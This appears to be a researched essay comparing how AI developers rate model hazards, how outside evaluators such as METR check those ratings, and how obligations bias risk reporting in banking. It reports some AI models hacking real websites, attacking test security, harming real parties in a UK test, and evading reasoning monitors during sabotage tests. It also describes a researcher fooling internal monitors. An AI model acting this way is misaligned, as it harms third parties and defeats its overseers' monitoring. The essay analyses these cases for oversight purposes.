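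| What a crossing requires | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Depends on the threshold | Tighter security for the model and, before release, a written case that the risk is acceptable |
| Who signs off | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a group of senior employees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | An internal governance body |
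| Who else has a role | A committee of the board oversees the decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each report | DeepMind aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not contained |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the procedure in most detail. Every three to six months, staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, only after making it. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create similar risks anyway.

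Anthropic's reports require outside review only when they cover a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its ratings were right.

The measures required when a model crosses a threshold vary widely. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters on the model's answers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. For new types of weapon, it promises equally strong protections across more uses. For misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic itself mainly plans to publish what it knows about the models and how it monitors them.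 The heaviest duties apply to automated research, and include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do more than Anthropic promises to do alone.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical, but applying it still takes a good deal of judgement. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI development by nine each year (three from more computing power times three from better algorithms), doubling the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or hardware, caused much of the speed-up. The company itself estimates the normal rate, measures the new one and decides what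 caused the difference.

Each developer chooses what to rate, so the ratings are hard to compare. OpenAI has a scale for hacking ability, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, even though the company kept Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, off general release partly because it was so good at hacking.

### When doubt is enough

Developers might not be able to prove that a model can help someone build a weapon until someone uses it to build one. Some therefore treat a model as having reached a given hazard level if they cannot rule out that it has.

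Anthropic graded its own model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and level 3 (ASL-3) applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

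OpenAI took the same approach to biology. In June 2025, as its models neared the High level, it described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated its new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind instead leaves a margin by setting an alert threshold below each of its levels.

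Doubt can survive a good test result. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous, and runs a test on which a dangerous model would score high 90% of the time and a safe model 5% of the time. The model scores low. The chance that it is dangerous is now:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4%

That is reassuring, but it is still twice the 2% at which society gained from a declaration in the threshold model. An easier test is much less informative. If a dangerous model always scores high on it and a safe one does so 95% of the time, a high score leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 31%. As models improve, more tests become too easy in this way, and the developer gradually loses the ability to rule anything out.

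Japan's nuclear regulator would have had to act sooner under such a rule, because by 24 March 2011 the range of iodine estimates for Fukushima already reached well into level 7.

The rule's strictness depends on how confident a company must be before it considers a danger ruled out. A developer that requires 98% confidence in safety will declare at a 2% chance of danger, while one that requires 80% will declare at 20%, as the self-interested owner does in the threshold model.

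Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 was a close call. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate entry-level AI research, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It then published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. This was a sensible hedge that met most of the obligation without declaring the threshold crossed, but it left the public without a clear answer on whether the model had crossed it.

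### Astra: 7 August to 3 September 2026

OpenAI first applied the rule to its Critical level in August 2026, after a few days of tests showed a large jump in the coding and hacking abilities of its then-unreleased model Astra. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it published that conclusion the next day. It had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

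This was much faster than at Fukushima, and an owner can move this quickly because it sees the results first. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments, limited network access and automatic monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

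Another event makes it harder to tell how much disruption the rating itself caused. Shortly before, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but because of the incident, not the rating, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and, in a separate attack, went from an ordinary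 user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert sessions that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI decided that this was enough for a Critical rating, though a company looking for a reason to stay at High could have asked for more targets.

OpenAI had by then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it raised the security standards for those runs. It restarted the main run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones on 1 September. The incident and the rating both contributed to these delays, and OpenAI did not separate their effects.

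OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses.

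OpenAI judged the safeguards itself, in the same announcement that declared the level. It wrote that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" and named no committee or official responsible for that judgement. Its main evidence came from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters back up the model's own refusals. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security instead. Sol tried to attack the security in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

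OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after the declaration. Outsiders had little time in those two days to examine the case for rating it Critical, let alone the case that the safeguards were adequate.

Some of Astra's safeguards depend on monitors that read its written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes get past the monitors. OpenAI considered this acceptable, partly because Astra broke security rules unprompted less often than Sol did. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in all settings.

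### Anthropic revises its own ratings

Unlike OpenAI's levels, Anthropic's Risk Reports estimate the risk of catastrophe that remains once safeguards are in place, in phrases such as "low" and "very low". The second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describe what changed.

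| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low | February's rating corrected to low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Automated research | Low | Low, with less confidence |

The correction to the February rating followed a failure in the safeguards that Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to check users' requests for help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught.

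Anthropic later used another of its models to search the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the failure raised the real-world risk, but it still changed the February rating because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other failures of this kind exist without its knowledge.

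Anthropic raised its misalignment rating more because of an outside test than because of anything it found in its own records. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and its normal safeguards off, and in several runs the model took harmful action against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. It wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it was less sure of them.

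Those arguments fill much of the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the misalignment rating from eight claims, and *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post, sets out the arithmetic behind most of them. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities and adds up the results:

risk = (probability that it exists) × (harm if it exists) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

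The probability is high for misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, so the low rating depends on the other two factors. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, Anthropic relies on the probability being very low, because it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop the harm.

The argument then depends almost entirely on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, because a clean record would prove little if they were. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubted that Anthropic would notice even behaviour that the models did not hide. In one of the company's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. thezvi still agreed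 that "low" was a better rating than "very low", because the argument had so many uncertain parts.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes reviewing the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model's review called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but criticised one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the public version left out an important incident. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the rating. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, but did not take the time to address them fully in the report. A model's favourable opinion of its own safety is weak evidence, but these criticisms are useful because readers outside the company could not have checked the full record themselves.

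The two ratings that did not change were harder to assess than before. In May, Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for new types of weapon, and it judged that its models did not meet the new version even though they might significantly help the people it worries about. On automated research, its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adopted, and that the company thought this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

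### Candour or advertising?

Both companies raised ratings that they could have justified leaving unchanged. In the threshold model, the owner would have waited for stronger evidence unless it gained something by declaring.

OpenAI may have benefited from Astra's Critical rating. Its release notice first describes Astra as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed, then announces the rating in the next sentence. For a business that wants to find security flaws in its own software, the highest rating for hacking is close to a recommendation. That publicity helps to offset a few weeks' delay.

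A company interested only in publicity could have boasted about Astra's hacking without pausing internal work or restricting the functions that the rating drew attention to. Most likely, OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to accept a delay, and found the announcement easier to make because a high rating also makes the product look impressive.

Anthropic's correction is harder to explain as advertising, since admitting that it left its weapons filters off for 11 months is unlikely to attract customers. That makes it the better evidence of candour, although it also had few consequences for Anthropic, whose heaviest duties depend on its capability thresholds and not on whether it calls a risk low or very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable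 than Mythos 5, but was not slowing development broadly.

A company can also rate a model's danger honestly and still be wrong to accept it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest hazard level on its scale, and released the model two days later because it had rated its own safeguards favourably. The safeguards rating may have been correct, but it decided the release, and the framework defines it much less precisely than it defines Critical.

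A developer acting in good faith can still overlook a risk. Anthropic's February rating was wrong because nobody preparing it had thought about the contractor platforms, and readers of the published report could not have discovered the omission. Anthropic itself had to find the mistake, decide how serious it was and choose the new rating.

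## Do outside evaluators agree with AI developers' ratings?

Outsiders who examine AI developers' ratings have usually accepted the risk level but criticised the developer's argument for it. The nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic's risk levels in four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In the last review, it also judged that Anthropic had publicly understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A British government institute agreed with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. These reviews cover only two companies, and both had considerable influence over what the outsiders could examine.

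### Right level, weak argument

In October 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak.

METR's May 2026 review was harsher. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. METR, which also saw some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were nearly useless for judging the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a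 "no", and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

METR also found that Anthropic's argument covered only the case where models take over research completely. AI could speed up AI research a great deal before then, and that speed-up could itself contribute to a catastrophe.

METR would probably have rejected the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. In effect, METR did its own rating and arrived at the same level. The March review had also relied on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, a record that developers don't have when they rate a model before release.

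METR then wrote a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, assuming that Anthropic would correct the survey result. METR advised readers to use the first review, which judged the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research before the August report. The newer threshold measures the pace of progress, which is close to what METR said the February argument left out. The timing alone does not show that the review prompted the change.

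Sources conflict on whether Anthropic raised this rating in August. METR gives the February level as "very low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by the security blogger, describes August's "low" as unchanged. METR's wording is probably more reliable because METR was reviewing the February report itself.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at less than double in the public version of its August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it "seems plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less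 than two".

The public statement matched the central estimate, so it was not false. But Anthropic's threshold is also two. Readers could easily have concluded that the company was comfortably below the threshold, when its own estimate put it almost there. If Anthropic had followed the approach it took with Opus 4, declaring the threshold crossed because it could not rule that out, the private estimate would have been enough to do so in August.

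METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. The two disagreed about how close Anthropic was to its threshold, and a company can cross a threshold while the risk remains low.

METR had unusually good access for this work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

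METR published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published evidence leaves much room for doubt. METR's main analysis used a score that combines many benchmarks and estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.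 METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

Anthropic's threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the two numbers may still be compatible. AI progress comes from extra computing power as well as better algorithms, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast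 for overall progress to be twice as fast. Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, research work has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### What happened in November 2026?

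Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold five days after METR's assessment came out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR's team starts work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its Risk Report, with the "not yet" statement |
| 29 October | METR's team finishes |
| Week of 2 November | Anthropic states in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
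| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 6 November | Cotra writes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already |
| 10 November | Anthropic states in an amended filing that it has met the threshold |

The dates don't prove that METR forced the announcement. Anthropic was already warning investors that week that it was close, and its own published estimates were well above normal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites one of at least 1.5 times, from about six weeks earlier, and another of about 1.7. A company selling shares can also be liable to investors if it leaves out a serious risk. METR was working from Anthropic's own data, so both could have reached the same view separately. However, Anthropic knew what METR would publish because it had reviewed the text for redactions.

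The two also gave different reasons. METR measured progress that had already happened. Anthropic based its announcement on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall pace, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The threshold can be met by progress the company observes or progress it expects, so Anthropic could agree with Cotra that it had met the threshold without conceding that its current models were the reason.

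Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people who approve its risk assessments, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. This agreement doesn't show whether either influenced the other. The August increase in Anthropic's misalignment rating is a clearer case of outside influence, because Anthropic cited the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 as a reason for it.

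### Agreement on Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could break into a well-secured system unaided. The network's design had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

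GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra won 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve wins out of 12 suggest a true success rate above about 78% on this network, since a model with a 78% chance of winning each run would win all 12 only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

However, all the runs used the same network, and a model has to find and exploit flaws in many systems to reach Critical that way. The test was also easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results add to OpenAI's own evidence, but they don't settle whether Astra meets the definition of Critical.

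Irregular, a security-testing company, worked with OpenAI to run separate tests of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports, as its main result, that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

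Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

Irregular, which did not use OpenAI's scale, judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That finding is in some tension with a Critical rating. The experts in OpenAI's own sessions may have got better performance from the model, or Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI does by well defended. Someone who saw only Irregular's results could reasonably have kept Astra at High. All three organisations found a large jump in ability from Sol to Astra, and the disagreement is over whether it was large enough for a Critical rating.

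Outside agreement with Astra's rating is weak evidence that developers' ratings are reliable in general. The usual worry is that a developer will rate its model too low, and Astra was rated at the highest level on the scale, so confirming that rating doesn't test whether the same company's low ratings are sound.

The institute's verdict also came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra. The institute published it on 1 December, 89 days after the release. It tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show whether OpenAI was right to judge those safeguards good enough for release.

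Outsiders have tested other safeguards directly and found weaknesses. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week exercise. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

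### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades companies' safety practices. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition in July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weighting of the indicators. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

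| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to hazard ratings. Companies earn credit for testing for dangerous abilities, explaining how they got the best performance out of their models, and letting outsiders check. But the panel did not retest the models, so the grade doesn't show whether a company chose the right hazard level for each one.

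The index is more useful for comparing companies and following them over time. For example, FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Someone who looked only at each model's rating could miss this, because the developers changed what they had promised to do at a given rating without changing the rating itself.

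Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

FLI also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Companies decide what to disclose, so a low grade can reflect bad practice or just secrecy. FLI gives companies credit on one indicator for answering its survey, and on another for endorsing calls to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy.

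### How independent are these outsiders?

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) called METR an "independent monitoring group". METR was independent in that it took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

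METR's dependence on developers for access is a bigger problem. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free use of them for its research. It would struggle to do much of this work if they stopped. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The UK institute is part of a government department, so its budget does not depend on the companies it tests, but it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with the safeguards off. Irregular also depends on cooperation. It thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" and did not say whether OpenAI had paid for the work.

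Anthropic's publication terms have become somewhat better for outsiders. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the company's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered to METR's findings.

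Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers now had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR has less reason to understate the acceleration, but it may worry about losing its access.

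Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. It could refuse individual requests for information, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Even an outsider with full access can have trouble judging whether a rating is right. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or disprove. "Low" has no number attached, so METR could agree that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low while also thinking that the models might have crossed a threshold meant as an early warning.

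### A small, selected sample

METR accepted Anthropic's risk level all four times, but four cases prove very little. Even if the four ratings were a random sample, a developer whose ratings deserved agreement only 47% of the time would get four agreements about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The cases are also closely related, since METR was reviewing Anthropic each time and two of the cases concerned the same model, Opus 4.6.

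The ratings that outside evaluators reviewed are not a random sample. Anthropic gave METR its access, and OpenAI worked with Irregular. A company that expects an embarrassing verdict can decline to invite evaluators, so the agreement rate is probably higher among companies that invite them than it would be across the industry. None of the verdicts on specific ratings described here concerns a company that FLI gave a D or an F.

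More cases should follow, since the UK institute expects to test other developers' models and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though each company can still influence which ones get access.

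## Do costly obligations push ratings down?

Costly obligations do push ratings down in banking, where researchers have measured the effect most precisely. Banks report lower risk on a loan when their estimate determines how much capital they must hold than when it doesn't. Data on disease outbreaks suggest the same effect, though less clearly. In aviation, a modest hazard classification let Boeing rely on a single sensor in the 737 MAX, but that classification seems to have resulted mainly from a mistaken assumption about pilots. AI developers have found ways to avoid the obligations that come with a high rating without lowering the rating itself.

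A rating can be too low because the rater knowingly understates the danger, sincerely accepts a comfortable reading of the evidence, or reaches the right level late. Few studies have evidence of what the rater believed and when, which is needed to tell these causes apart. Cost is also only one influence on ratings. Japan took a month to reach INES level 7, although that level triggers no emergency duties. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the rating contributed to a delay.

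### German banks and their borrowers

A bank funds its loans partly with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum, and banks usually want to hold as little as they can. Under the standard rules in Germany, an unsecured loan of €100 million to a typical company requires €8 million of capital, however risky the company is. Since 2007, regulators have also let large banks use their own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year. The same loan then requires about €5.2 million if the bank's estimate is 0.38%, the median in the German data, and €6.1 million if it is 0.54%.

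Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the gradual introduction of this system. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted it, and supervisors had to approve each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time. From 2008 to 2012, the bank's estimates therefore determined the capital required for only some of its loans, but it reported estimates for both groups.

Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once. For the same company in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22 to 29% lower when the estimate determined the bank's capital. A company's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it, so the two estimates should have been similar.

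They were also too low compared with what happened. The table groups the loans whose capital depended on the bank's estimate.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital required using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
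| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The recession of 2008 and 2009 does not explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Poor models do not explain it either, because the approved models were somewhat better at identifying which borrowers would default.

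The banks charged more interest on the loans they rated as safer, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that the people setting prices saw a risk that the official estimates left out. Underestimation was also worse at banks with little capital to spare. The interest rates are less certain than the other results, because Behn and colleagues had to estimate them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

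Other results are consistent with honest error. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. They underestimated risk most in loans made after the reform. That could happen without anyone deliberately lowering an estimate, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud. Their study is strong evidence that the obligation lowered the estimates, but weaker evidence of what the bankers believed.

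### Banks short of capital

If capital requirements push estimates down, the banks with the least capital should report the lowest risks. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this by comparing what 15 banks reported between 2010 and 2013 about large American loans that several of them shared.

Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. Their estimates were up to one percentage point lower than those of banks with high capital, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some being bolder than others. Estimates from low-capital banks also explained the interest rates on loans less well, so they seem to have left out information that the lenders used to set those rates.

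This method can detect a tilt relative to other banks, but it cannot show which bank was right, since all of them could be too optimistic. Disagreement alone is not evidence of a tilt. Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks differed widely on the default risk of shared loans, but only a few were consistently above or below the median. The banks differed more consistently in how much they expected to lose if a borrower defaulted. For an identical set of loans, the bank with the highest loss estimates would have needed twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest.

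The German and American studies also disagree about which loans' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement in loans to the safest companies, and Plosser and Santos found it in loans to riskier ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the capital formula, which is steep at low default risks and flatter at high ones. Where the formula is steep, a small cut in the risk estimate saves a lot of capital, so a bank gains most by understating the risk of its safest loans. Where it is flatter, a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount, so the bigger cuts should appear in its riskier loans. Because the same explanation fits both results, neither gives it much support. Comparisons of the same borrower across banks are better evidence.

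### Risk estimates that test themselves

Banks also rate the risk of the securities they trade. They report the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. However much risk a bank takes, if it reports that risk accurately, its losses will exceed that figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these excess losses at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, close to what accurate reporting would produce, but it varied from 0.09 before 2007 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The banks' risk estimates looked accurate on average because they were too high in calm years and far too low in the crisis.

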